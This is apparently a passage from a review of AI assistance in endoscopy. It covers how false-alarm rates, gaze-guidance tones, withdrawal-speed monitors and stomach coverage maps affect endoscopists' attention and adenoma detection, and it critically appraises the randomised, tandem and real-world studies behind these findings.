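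Holzwanger and colleagues recommend counting a box as a false positive only if it lasts at least two seconds, because this gives the endoscopist time to wash away bubbles or inflate the bowel to flatten a fold. By that rule, the same software produces one false positive in about 20 examinations. But they credited the software with finding a polyp however briefly the box appeared, so brief boxes could count for the software but not against it. *Performance of an artificial intelligence system versus endoscopists for interrogation of scars*, a study of regrowth where doctors had removed polyps, applies a two-second minimum to both correct and false detections, which is fairer.

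The two-second rule is a poor choice for studying attention. The median false prompt in the live examinations lasted about a quarter of a second, so the rule would exclude most of the prompts that might have distracted the endoscopist. Counting every prompt could overstate the distraction if endoscopists fail to notice the shortest ones, although the video results suggest that even very short prompts can attract the gaze.

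False-positive counts vary with the system and the setting as well as the definition. Luo and colleagues cite a Thai study by Tiankanon and colleagues that counted only boxes lasting at least half a second. In that study, the CAD EYE system produced 2.87 false positives a minute and Deep-GI produced 1.55. With the same minimum, the Wision software produced about two per examination. EndoAdd produced 0.84 a minute in the selected clips and 2.77 in live examinations, so a rate from test videos may be a poor guide to the rate in practice.

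False alarms are also more frequent when the bowel is less clean, and stool and bubbles already make the search harder. Holzwanger and colleagues counted 36.5 false boxes per examination when bowel preparation was fair or poor and 23.7 when it was good or excellent.

### Whether more false alarms mean fewer adenomas found

Some endoscopists dislike the false alarms enough to leave the software off. At the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, CADe was optional, and endoscopists turned it on in only half of examinations. MDedge reports that 82.4% of respondents to a survey there were concerned about too many false positives and 58.8% found the system too distracting. These findings do not show that false alarms reduce detection when the software is on.

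*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. Eight experienced endoscopists at a hospital in Seoul examined 3,047 patients with system A, system B or no CADe. In tests on recorded video, both systems detected all 80 polyps, but A produced far more false prompts.

| | No CADe | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
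| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
| False prompts per minute, test videos | – | 3.28 | 1.24 |
| Mean inspection time | 7.1 min | 7.6 min | 7.6 min |
| ADR | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| APC | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, patients examined with system B were 17% more likely to have an adenoma found than those examined with system A (confidence interval 5% to 30%). Chung and colleagues suggest a "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make endoscopists less attentive to true ones. This effect would lower h1, the chance that the clinician accepts a correct mark, in the formula for the share found.

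The systems differed mainly in false boxes lasting between a tenth of a second and one second. In 50 minutes of test video, system A produced 117 of these and system B produced 11. B produced more false boxes lasting up to a tenth of a second, with 41 against A's 22. Chung and colleagues think such short flashes rarely attract much attention, although the median false prompt in Luo's clips was even shorter. Only two of A's false boxes and one of B's lasted more than two seconds, so the systems would have looked almost equally good under the two-second rule.

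Time spent looking at false prompts does not seem to explain the gap of seven percentage points in ADR. At the rates in the test videos, system A would have produced about 15 more false prompts per examination than B. If endoscopists looked at 65% of those for 1.1 seconds each, as in the live EndoAdd examinations, they lost only about 11 seconds, or 2.4% of the inspection time. A loss of trust in the prompts could have a larger effect, but Chung and colleagues did not record how often endoscopists dismissed a box around a real lesion.

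The systems also differed in training data and speed. The developers trained system B on images of 8,756 polyps and system A on images of 3,121, so B may have been better at recognising unusual polyps even though both scored 100% on the test set. System B took 1.0 seconds to mark a polyp, compared with 0.5 for A, which makes B's better result more surprising. The researchers did not randomise patients. Half of the endoscopy rooms had CADe, and the allocation followed the hospital's routine schedule. The endoscopists did not know that the study was about false alarms, which reduces one source of bias, but differences between the patients could still explain part of the gap.

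*Assessment of the role of false-positive alerts in computer-aided polyp detection* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared different rates of false alarms more directly. Ten endoscopists took part in a crossover experiment with 56 colonoscopy videos and false-positive rates of up to 20 a minute. Computer-aided detection (CADe) lowered the share of polyps they missed when there were fewer than five false positives a minute, but the benefit weakened as the rate rose.

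The team then reanalysed a randomised trial of 956 patients in Wuhan. ADR was 14.8% in the group without AI. In the CADe group, it was 27.8% in examinations with up to five false positives a minute and 11.9% in those with more. On these figures, CADe helped a great deal when false alarms were infrequent but did not help when they were frequent.

The trial randomly assigned patients to CADe or no CADe, but it did not randomize the number of false alarms. Examinations with more than five false alarms a minute may have involved dirtier bowels, where endoscopists would find fewer adenomas with or without the software. To check this, researchers could run the software on recordings of patients examined without CADe and see whether ADR was also lower where it would have produced many false alarms. If so, the condition of the bowel would explain at least part of the difference.

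The crossover experiment is therefore the better evidence that false alarms themselves reduce the benefit, but it does not show that current products produce enough of them to have this effect. Luo and colleagues list rates of 0.84 to 3.28 false alarms a minute for several systems, including their own, all below the level at which Zhang and colleagues saw the benefit begin to fade. But Chung and colleagues saw no increase in ADR with a system that produced 3.28 a minute in tests, so five a minute is not an established safe limit. A stronger experiment would use a single detector and add different numbers of false boxes to the same videos, leaving the boxes around real polyps unchanged, so that any change in the number of polyps found would be due to the false alarms alone.

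## Prompts that direct the search instead of marking lesions

A detection box directs the endoscopist's gaze to one spot the software has picked out. Other software prompts endoscopists to look towards the edge of the screen, slow down, or return to an area they have not yet seen, and leaves them to find lesions themselves. In the formula for the share found, using only this kind of software sets a, the chance that the AI marks a visible lesion, to zero. The share found is then e × h0, where h0 now applies to every visible lesion. Such prompts can therefore help only by bringing more of the lining into view or by helping the endoscopist notice more of the visible lesions.

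### Tones that guide the gaze

The Japanese trial of gaze guidance mentioned earlier is called EYE-SIGHT. According to AGA, Ono and colleagues randomly assigned 400 patients at four institutions to guided or usual withdrawal. Eighteen endoscopists, both experts and non-experts, performed the examinations. An eye-tracker mounted on the screen followed their gaze, and the software divided the picture into a five-by-five grid, treating the 16 outer cells as the edge. In the guided group, the software played a high tone while the endoscopist looked at the edge and a low warning tone the rest of the time. In the control group, the endoscopist heard a continuous tone unrelated to gaze.

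| | Guided | Usual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze directed at the edge | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| APC (the main outcome) | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| ADR | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Observation time | 8.4 min | 8.0 min |

If each group had about 200 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference in ADR runs from roughly 4 to 24 points. The trial is therefore good evidence of a benefit, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

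Guidance changed endoscopists' gaze only modestly. The outer cells cover 64% of the screen, but endoscopists looked at them about a quarter of the time without guidance and a third of the time with it, a difference of about 40 seconds over eight minutes. The low tone must therefore have sounded for about two-thirds of a guided withdrawal. The warning changed where endoscopists looked, even though they mostly did not comply with it.

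The benefit was concentrated among endoscopists who had directed less than 26% of their gaze at the edge before guidance. Those who had looked there more did not improve. This suggests that the direction of gaze mattered, since trying harder should have helped both groups. The comparison is rough because only 18 endoscopists were divided between the groups, but it strengthens the case that Lami and colleagues' correlation between outward gaze and detection is partly causal.

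### How far out to look

An earlier trial tested how close to the edge endoscopists should look. Nagai, Ishibashi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal visual gaze pattern of endoscopists for improving adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 189 patients to a control group or to guidance with a four-by-four, five-by-five or six-by-six grid. A finer grid has a narrower outer band, so endoscopists had to look further out to follow the guidance. ADR was 68.9% and APC was 1.82 with the finest grid, compared with 30.8% and 0.59 without guidance.

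These results are too good to take at face value. If patients in the two groups had the same average number of adenomas, the endoscopists working without guidance missed at least 68% of the adenomas in their patients. All five were experts who had performed more than 3,000 colonoscopies each, and tandem studies put the usual miss rate at 22–26%. With only about 47 patients per group, the patients examined with the finest grid may have had more adenomas by chance. The same calculation for EYE-SIGHT gives a miss rate of at least 29% without guidance, which is high but believable because tandem studies underestimate misses.

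Nagai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.985 between the number of grid divisions and APC. Their P value matches a calculation from four data points, one for each group, so the correlation shows little more than that the four averages rose roughly in a line. It does not establish six by six as the best grid. There must be a limit, since an endoscopist who looked only at the edge would miss polyps in the middle.

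The later analysis of eye movements in this trial by Ishibashi and colleagues suggests that some parts of the edge are more useful than others. Endoscopists directed about 3% of their gaze at the top row of the screen, with no clear difference between examinations with and without a detected adenoma. Directing more than 13% of their gaze at the bottom row was associated with 2.5 times the odds of finding an adenoma and 2.2 times the odds of finding an advanced one, after adjustment for other factors. A tone linked only to the bottom row might therefore work better than one linked to the whole edge. This is still a hypothesis because nobody assigned endoscopists to look there.

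The same analysis found no significant difference in gaze patterns between withdrawals of eight minutes or more and shorter ones. Withdrawal time is therefore a poor indicator of where an endoscopist looks.

### Speed warnings with and without boxes

Software can also monitor how fast the endoscopist withdraws the scope by measuring how similar successive video frames are. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system on efficacy*, tested a speed dial that used this method at a hospital in Wuhan. Its pointer entered a red zone when withdrawal was too fast. They randomly assigned 1,076 patients to examinations with detection boxes, the speed dial, both or neither, partly to find out whether two sets of prompts would overload the endoscopist.

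| | Neither | Boxes | Speed dial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 271 | 268 | 269 | 268 |
| ADR | 14.8% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| APC | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Share of frames above the speed limit | 27.2% | 25.4% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Patients with an adenoma of 10 mm or more | 2 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

Neither set of prompts noticeably changed the other's effect on ADR. Boxes alone raised ADR by 6.5 percentage points, and the dial alone raised it by 9.8. If these effects were additive, ADR with both would be 31.1%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. However, the margin of error on this comparison is about plus or minus 10 points, so the study could have missed moderate interference.

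Yao and colleagues conclude that the dial made CADe significantly more effective, but that adding boxes to the dial did not significantly change ADR. Boxes added nearly the same amount with the dial on (6.1 points) as with it off (6.5 points), so the nonsignificant result doesn't show that boxes are of little use once endoscopists withdraw at a steady speed.

The speed data show no sign that boxes made endoscopists hurry, as they might if trusting the software made them steer with less care. With boxes alone, endoscopists exceeded the speed limit in slightly fewer frames than with no prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. The dial did reduce the share of fast frames, without significantly lengthening the withdrawal (excluding time spent on biopsies and polyp removal), so endoscopists seem to have spread their time more evenly.

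The difference in large adenomas is harder to explain. Endoscopists found them in 20 of the 537 patients examined with the dial and in four of the 539 examined without it. Endoscopists rarely miss adenomas this size, so a steadier withdrawal should not increase detection fivefold. Chance or a difference between the two groups of patients probably accounts for much of the gap.

A speed monitor did not help at a Boston hospital. *Speedometer for withdrawal time monitoring during colonoscopy* (2022) compares 166 patients examined before the hospital introduced the monitor with 166 examined afterwards. Mean withdrawal time went from 9 minutes 7 seconds to 9 minutes 9 seconds, and the adenoma detection rate (ADR) went from 45.2% to 45.8%.

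Several factors may explain the different results. The Boston endoscopists already had an ADR three times as high as the Wuhan control group's, which left less room for improvement. An observer was in the room during both periods, and endoscopists tend to withdraw more slowly when they know someone is monitoring them. The Boston device sounded an alarm only when the endoscopist exceeded the speed limit, whereas the Wuhan dial showed the speed continuously. The Boston study was small enough that it could have missed an ADR gain of up to about 11 points, so it does not refute the Wuhan result. Still, it makes it unsafe to assume that speed warnings help endoscopists who already perform well.

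### Maps of the stomach areas not yet seen

Gastroscopy is the examination of the gullet, the stomach and the first part of the small bowel. The stomach has recognisable regions, and a Japanese protocol described in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Endoscopic Diagnosis of Gastric Cancer* requires at least 22 photographs to cover them. So software can check off each region as it appears on screen.

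Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Randomised controlled trial of WISENSE, a real-time quality improving system*, describe a system that shows a model of the stomach beside the video and fills it in as the endoscopist covers 26 sites. A neural network identifies the site in each frame, and a second program uses nine consecutive frames to decide whether to mark a site as seen. During training, the second program gained three points for a correct mark and lost six for a wrong one, which made it cautious about marking sites.

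An endoscopist may skip a site that the map wrongly shows as seen, so caution is useful. Skipping the site would be an error of omission from automation bias, even though the system marks no lesions. In tests on 107 recorded examinations, WISENSE wrongly marked about 5% of unseen sites as seen. It also left about 12% of seen sites unmarked, which would only lead the endoscopist to re-examine them.

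Three later studies tested similar maps. *Evaluation of the effects of an artificial intelligence system on endoscopy quality* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2021) tested ENDOANGEL, the successor to WISENSE. *Effect of a Computer-Aided Device for Detecting Gastric Neoplasms* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by far the largest study, tested a newer version of ENDOANGEL. Both studies were randomised. *Artificial intelligence-assisted esophagogastroduodenoscopy improves procedure quality for endoscopists in early stages* (Chan, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which was not randomised, tested a system called Cerebro with eight trainees in Hong Kong.

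| Software | Patients analysed | Mean unseen sites, without and with software | Inspection time, without and with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISENSE | 303, one hospital | 5.8 and 1.5 of 26 | 4.2 and 5.0 min |
| ENDOANGEL | 1,002, five hospitals | 9.8 and 5.4 of 26 | 4.4 and 5.4 min |
| Cerebro | 466, one hospital | 7.8 and 2.0 of 27 | 12.3 and 12.8 min |
| ENDOANGEL-GN | 29,514, 24 hospitals | 2.5 and 1.1 | 7.0 and 7.4 min |

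The maps consistently led endoscopists to cover more of the stomach. The effect varied in size between endoscopists, and three of the 14 in the five-hospital trial showed no significant change. Even with the map, endoscopists in that trial left about as many sites unseen as those in the WISENSE trial did without one, so a map does not guarantee a complete examination.

It is much less clear whether covering more of the stomach helped endoscopists find more lesions. In the largest trial, they found a gastric neoplasm (a cancer or a growth that could become one) in 1.42% of patients with the software and 1.25% without it, based on expert pathologists' review of the tissue. The relative increase was 13%, with a confidence interval from an 8% decrease to a 38% increase. Dong and colleagues conclude that the AI did not improve detection.

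That result does not show that the map is useless, because the expected benefit is so small. If this version also tracked 26 sites and the neoplasms were spread evenly among them, seeing 1.45 more sites would raise detection by about 6%, from 1.25% to 1.33% of patients. Confirming that difference would take more than 300,000 patients in each group. The benefit could be larger if lesions tend to be in places that endoscopists overlook, as some evidence suggests. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that 68% of small gastric cancers in China occur along the lesser curvature, the stomach's inner curve. In their study, endoscopists failed to inspect one part of that curve in 56% of control patients, compared with 8.5% of patients examined with the map.

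The trial's results also cannot separate the effect of the map from that of the lesion boxes, which the same software displayed. In *AI-Assisted Endoscopy*, Zhou (2026) reviews the trial and notes that endoscopists had to take a biopsy whenever a box turned red. Some endoscopists in the control group switched the AI on to evaluate lesions, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. Among endoscopists with less than three years' experience, the detection rate was 1.44% with the software and 0.78% without it. This group could plausibly benefit, but the comparison was one of several exploratory ones.

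Zhou also cites a tandem trial of 1,812 patients in which an ENDOANGEL system lowered the miss rate for gastric neoplasms by 78% (confidence interval 26% to 93%). ENDOANGEL marks lesions as well as unseen areas, so the reduction may have come entirely from the boxes marking lesions. Otherwise, this trial would be the most direct evidence on missed lesions.

Experts nevertheless favour the approach. The panel behind *World Endoscopy Organization Position Statements for Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Diagnosis* unanimously recommended developing AI that reduces unseen areas and increases detection. Mimi Tan, a gastroenterologist interviewed for AGA's *AI system offers no benefit in upper endoscopy, study finds*, considers fewer unseen areas and longer inspection meaningful improvements in themselves. These are reasonable goals, but a site counts as seen once it has been in view, even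 if the endoscopist gave it hardly any attention. Cerebro partly addresses this by requiring at least two seconds at each site.

### Effort, small adenomas and lasting habits

Prompts can evidently widen a search as well as narrow it. EYE-SIGHT provides the clearest evidence because it measured gaze, whereas the speed and stomach trials measured only how endoscopists moved the scope and what appeared on screen.

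In all these studies, the endoscopists knew when they were receiving prompts and may have tried harder. The continuous tone in EYE-SIGHT's control group rules out an effect of sound alone, but it did not remind endoscopists that the software was judging their gaze. A better control would play the high and low tones recorded during someone else's examination. If endoscopists found as many adenomas with these tones as with tones that tracked their own gaze, alertness would explain the gain better than looking outwards.

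The types of adenoma found also limit the value of the ADR gain. Guidance in EYE-SIGHT increased detection of flat adenomas and those measuring 5 to 9 mm, but AGA reports no clear difference for lesions of 10 mm or more, advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions. A trial of 400 patients could not reliably detect a small improvement for large and advanced adenomas. The result for sessile serrated lesions is more disappointing, because they are easy to overlook and a wider search ought to help find them. However, they are also uncommon, so the trial may have been too small to show a benefit. Every participating endoscopist already had an ADR of at least 25%, so the effect on endoscopists with lower ADRs, whose patients have the most to gain, is unknown.

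Ishibashi and colleagues suggest using gaze guidance together with CADe. In principle, the tones could counteract any narrowing caused by the boxes and help endoscopists find lesions that the AI leaves unmarked. They could also compete with the boxes for attention, especially if the detection software makes sounds of its own. A four-group trial like the one in Wuhan could test both possibilities if it also tracked gaze and counted the unmarked lesions endoscopists found.

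It is also unknown whether the wider search continues after the prompts stop. Chan and colleagues hope that trainees who use Cerebro will learn to cover all 27 sites without it. Their trainees worked first without the software and then with it, so ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement. The study did not test them without the software again afterwards. Zhou reports that in the large gastroscopy trial, endoscopists with previous exposure to AI found more neoplasms than those without. That could be a lasting benefit of AI, or better endoscopists may have been more likely to use it.

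The EYE-SIGHT recordings might partly show whether guidance creates a lasting habit. The trial randomised patients, not endoscopists, so the same endoscopist could perform both guided and unguided examinations during the trial. If guidance created a habit, endoscopists should have looked at the edge more in their later unguided examinations than in their earlier ones. Guidance could also make unguided examinations worse, particularly with the stomach map, because an endoscopist who relies on it may stop keeping track of which areas they have covered.

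## Missed lesions in randomised trials and in routine practice

A change in how endoscopists search matters to patients mainly if it changes which lesions are missed. The most direct test is tandem colonoscopy, in which a second examination reveals some of the lesions missed in the first. In most tandem trials of CADe, researchers randomly assign patients to have the software on for the first examination and off for the second, or the reverse, and then compare how much was missed in the first examinations.

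### The early tandem trials

Tandem trials before 2025 mostly favoured CADe, often by a wide margin. *Third Eye?*, a review of AI in endoscopy, describes two of them. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, endoscopists missed 13.9% of adenomas with CADe and 40.0% without it. In another trial, of 280 patients, the miss rates were 15.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it, and the improvement came from flat adenomas and those of 5 mm or less. A US trial by Glissen Brown and colleagues also found more misses when the first examination was unaided, but MDedge reports that the difference was not significant for advanced adenomas.

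*Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence review for NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. It found tandem results for five CADe systems, with best estimates of the reduction in the miss rate ranging from 34% to 57%. Four of the five reductions were statistically significant.

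Randomising the order of the examinations is essential when each patient has two. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy*, a 2026 review, describes a Vietnamese study that always used CADe and a colour-enhancing light in the second examination. That examination found additional polyps, but a repeat examination without any new technology would also have found some of them.

### Lesions that both examinations miss

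Even when the order of examinations is random, the miss rates measured in a tandem trial differ from the true rates. In an invented example, a group of patients has 1,000 adenomas, all equally easy to find. An examination with CADe finds 80% of the adenomas present, and one without it finds 70%.

| | CADe first, unaided second | Unaided first, CADe second |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first examination | 800 | 700 |
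| Found only in the second | 140 | 240 |
| Never found | 60 | 60 |
| True miss rate of the first examination | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Miss rate the trial would report | 14.9% | 25.5% |

Besides understating both miss rates, the trial exaggerates the benefit of CADe, because lesions missed in the unaided examination are then looked for with the software, while those missed in the CADe examination are looked for without it. The true reduction in the miss rate here is a third, but the trial would report 42%.

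In real patients, more adenomas would go unseen in both examinations than in this example. A flat adenoma that is almost the same colour as the lining is still hard to see a few minutes later, often with the same endoscopist looking for it. Troya and colleagues found that the polyps the software was slow to mark were often the ones people were slow to report. A lesion that is hard for both may therefore never be counted, although it is the kind an endoscopist might fail to catch when the software misses it.

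A tandem trial also does not show why a lesion was missed. A comment in The Hospitalist's *Augment, but not replace* attributes misses in the US trial to polyps that never came into view. Miss rates cannot confirm that explanation, because an adenoma found in the second examination might have been hidden during the first, visible with no AI box around it, or inside a box that the endoscopist dismissed.

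Endoscopists' behaviour can also distort the results. Endoscopists in these trials know that a second examination will follow, and *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* cautions that they may search differently during that examination. They may also search less carefully the first time, particularly if they expect the software to help them later. This could be one reason why unaided examinations in the early CADe trials missed 32–40% of adenomas, compared with 22–26% in older tandem studies.

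### A tandem trial without a benefit

*Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System* (Davila-Piñón, Díez Martín and colleagues, 2025), a study in Spain, found no reduction in misses. Twenty expert endoscopists examined each of their patients both with and without PolyDeep, and the analysis included 240 patients. The endoscopists missed 21.3% of adenomas with PolyDeep and 18.1% without it. With 445 adenomas in total, the margin of error runs from about four percentage points fewer misses with PolyDeep to 11 points more, so a halving of the miss rate, as in the early trials, is unlikely here.

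The order of the examinations should have made PolyDeep look better than it was, so the result is fairly unfavourable to this product when experts use it. It is less informative about other products or weaker endoscopists. The researchers had planned for a miss rate of 30% without the software, but their endoscopists' actual rate was much lower. None of the endoscopists had practised with PolyDeep beforehand. Davila-Piñón and colleagues also suggest that tiredness from double examinations, or feeling in competition with the software, may have affected how the endoscopists searched.

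### More adenomas, but mostly small ones

Most trials of CADe are parallel trials, in which each patient has one examination, with or without the software. They cannot measure misses directly, but if randomisation has made the two groups similar, a higher ADR in one group means that fewer patients in that group had all their adenomas missed.

A commentary on cancer.fr puts the pooled relative increase in adenoma detection rate (ADR) with AI at about 24%. Downes and colleagues analysed eight products separately and found a higher ADR with each, although the increase was not significant for two of them. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 43 randomised trials that also found a significant increase, but rated the quality of the evidence as very low and found signs that unfavourable trials had gone unpublished.

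The size of the extra adenomas matters more than their number. Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, studied 1,009 people in Italy who had a colonoscopy because a screening test had found blood in their stool. The adenoma detection rate was 67.6% with the GI Genius software and 59.8% without it. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas in 21.3% and 20.5% of patients, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found 247 more adenomas with the software, and 238 of those were smaller than 5 mm.

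In a Danish trial, reported by Bräuner, Bielik and colleagues (2025) in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, four hospitals alternated between two weeks with GI Genius and two weeks without it. The adenoma detection rate was 59.1% with the software and 46.6% without. Of the 101 additional adenomas, 90 measured 5 mm or less and only two measured 10 mm or more.

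The largest trial to focus on dangerous lesions, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues, 2023), randomised 3,213 people in Spain with a positive stool test. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2023) reports that endoscopists found advanced neoplasia (advanced growths, including cancers) in 34.8% of patients with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 34.6% without it. The confidence interval runs from an 8% relative decrease to a 10% relative increase.

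These results are weaker evidence against CADe than they appear, because endoscopists miss few advanced adenomas. Spada and colleagues cite a miss rate of 9%. If endoscopists find 91 of every 100, software that revealed the other nine would raise the number found by only about 10%. In the Italian trial, that would have meant finding advanced adenomas in at most 22.5% of patients instead of 20.5%. Confirming such a difference would take about 6,600 patients in each group, and the trial had about 500. Even the Spanish trial cannot quite rule out the possibility that CADe reveals nearly every missed advanced lesion.

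Reviews differ on whether CADe improves detection of advanced lesions. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) describes a meta-analysis that found more adenomas per colonoscopy but no difference in advanced neoplasia. Spada and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, covering a broader range of patients, that found CADe increased detection of advanced lesions, though less in people with a positive stool test. Both findings are compatible with a small benefit in some groups of patients.

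Sessile serrated lesions are more worrying because endoscopists miss many of them, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Spada and colleagues cite a miss rate of 27% for serrated polyps, yet endoscopists in their trial found sessile serrated lesions in about 18% of patients with or without CADe. In the review by Downes and colleagues, estimated detection was higher with most products, but none of the increases was significant. If CADe leaves many of these lesions unmarked, finding them depends heavily on the endoscopist's own search.

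More boxes can also lead endoscopists to remove more polyps unnecessarily. In a 2023 pooled analysis reported by ACP, endoscopists removed 0.52 harmless polyps per colonoscopy with CADe and 0.34 without it, or about one extra for every five or six examinations.

### Endoscopists who already find a great deal

In one randomised trial, endoscopists found fewer adenomas with CADe than without it. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans*, studied four physicians with very high detection rates at a US veterans' hospital. The physicians found an adenoma in 85 of 124 patients with the software (68.5%) and in 96 of 120 without it (80.0%). They also found fewer adenomas per colonoscopy with the software (1.79 against 2.53).

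Wei and colleagues conclude that CADe may not suit every endoscopist. With so few patients, the true reduction in ADR could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 percentage points. ADR was lower with the software for three of the four physicians and higher for one. The article gives a P value below 0.0001 for one physician's decline, from 26 of 35 patients to 19 of 36, but those counts give about 0.06. The trial is a reason to look for harm among endoscopists with high detection rates, but it is too small to show that it occurs.

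Other trials with experienced endoscopists have found little or no benefit, but no clear harm. ReachMD describes a trial of 914 patients in German private practices in which the EndoMind system did not significantly improve ADR. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, CADe also did not help at expert centres treating people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. Endoscopists in that trial spent about 15 minutes on withdrawal, which probably left little for the software to add. In the Danish trial, however, endoscopists with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies benefited about as much as those with fewer.

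### What happened when hospitals installed the software

Trials can mislead if endoscopists change their behaviour because researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). In *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tried to study something closer to ordinary use at Stanford. They installed GI Genius in one endoscopy unit for three months, provided the standard training and did not share their expectations with the endoscopists. The 24 endoscopists could leave the software off, but they used it in 97% of eligible examinations.

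The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 40.1% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 41.8% in a matched set of earlier examinations, and the number of adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) was 0.78 with CADe and 0.89 in the earlier set. The researchers compared these changes with those at five units without the software, adjusting for differences between patients. CADe was estimated to raise the odds of finding an adenoma by 14%, but the confidence interval ran from a 17% reduction to a 56% increase. The study is too imprecise to show that CADe does not work in practice, despite what its title implies.

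A far larger study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), did find a benefit when the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) gave GI Genius to randomly selected hospitals. The analysis covered 42 hospitals with the software, 97 without it and more than 334,000 colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

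| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ADR at hospitals given CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| ADR at control hospitals | 51.8% | 51.1% |

After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher when CADe was available. This is well within the range of the Stanford result, so the two studies do not conflict. ADR rose even among endoscopists who started above 65%, so the decline Wei and colleagues saw is less likely to apply to endoscopists with high ADRs in general.

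The VA study did not find more sessile serrated lesions with CADe, and it had no data on polyp size or advanced adenomas. It therefore supports a gain in ADR in routine practice but does not show whether the gain included the lesions most likely to become cancer.

A British trial in routine practice, COLO-DETECT, also found that GI Genius increased detection of precancerous polyps, according to MDedge's *AI-Aided Colonoscopy’s ‘Intelligent’ Module Ups Polyp Detection*. So trials and routine practice may differ only in how much detection improves. Allowing for the slight fall at the control hospitals, ADR in the VA rose by about five percentage points, compared with eight in the Italian trial and more than 12 in the Danish one.

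### A trial hidden from the endoscopists

Downes and colleagues note that all the CADe trials in their review were unblinded. Blinding is difficult because endoscopists can see whether the screen is showing boxes. Those who hope the new device will succeed might inspect folds more carefully while it is running, or put less effort into the unaided examinations, and either would inflate the apparent benefit. Endoscopists determined to outdo the software could reduce that apparent benefit.

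Von Renteln and colleagues dealt with this problem by concealing the experiment in a Canadian trial, published in 2026 as the conference abstract *Computer-Aided Adenoma Detection in Routine Colonoscopy: A Concealed Multicenter Randomized Trial*. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Real-time Adenoma Detection and Classification During Colonoscopies*, they planned to randomly assign 1,596 patients to a room with or without GI Genius. The allocation balanced the groups by hospital and endoscopist, so that each endoscopist would work under both conditions.

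Syfrah lists patients, the clinicians caring for them, and the people assessing the outcomes as blinded. The endoscopists were blinded only in the sense that they did not know a trial was comparing their results with and without the software's boxes. They could see the boxes, and they were free to leave the software off.

Concealing the trial from endoscopists matters because it partly tests their behaviour. If endoscopists relax when the software is on, they are more likely to do so in an ordinary working week than in a study where they know researchers will count every adenoma. Concealment allows the trial to capture any such lapse, along with any usual tendency to ignore the software's boxes.

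Letting endoscopists choose whether to use CADe makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the software raises ADR by eight percentage points when it is on, but endoscopists switch it on in only half of examinations. ADR would differ by four points between the rooms with and without CADe, and a trial of this size would detect that difference only about a third of the time. A null result could mean that CADe had not helped, that endoscopists had not used it, or that the trial was too small. The researchers would need to know when the software was on to separate these explanations.

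### Why the benefit varies

Ladabaum and colleagues suggest several ways endoscopists could cancel out the software's help. Endoscopists might dismiss a suspicious spot because it has no box, which would lower h0 in the formula for the share found, or dismiss correct boxes, which would lower h1. The researchers worry most that endoscopists might expose the lining less thoroughly because they trust the software to ensure a good examination. This would lower e, which has the largest effect on the total.

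The Stanford data do not directly support any of these explanations. Procedure times did not change, which is weak evidence against hurrying, but an endoscopist can take just as long and still look behind fewer folds. The same researchers suggest that in the earlier randomised trials, by contrast, having CADe on may have encouraged endoscopists to expose the lining better. Both ideas could be tested by measuring how much of the lining came into view in recordings. A trial could also exaggerate the benefit of AI if routine use had made its endoscopists worse at the unassisted examinations in the control group.

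Another explanation is that endoscopists outside trials use the software in different ways. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists with experience of CADe after the concealed trial had finished. They describe three levels of delegation, meaning how much of the detection work the endoscopist hands over:

- In primary delegation, the endoscopist treats a box as the first evidence of a polyp and responds to it immediately.
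- In supervisory delegation, the endoscopist searches as usual and keeps the software in the background as a safety net.
- In minimal delegation, the endoscopist ignores the software or switches it off.

None of the interviewees relied on CADe alone. Early-career endoscopists relied on it most, often responding to every box, and found that it made them less afraid of missing something. Mid-career endoscopists had learned, usually after a long period of adjustment, to search independently and consult the boxes selectively. Most late-career endoscopists had stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them and they doubted that it found polyps that mattered. Several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

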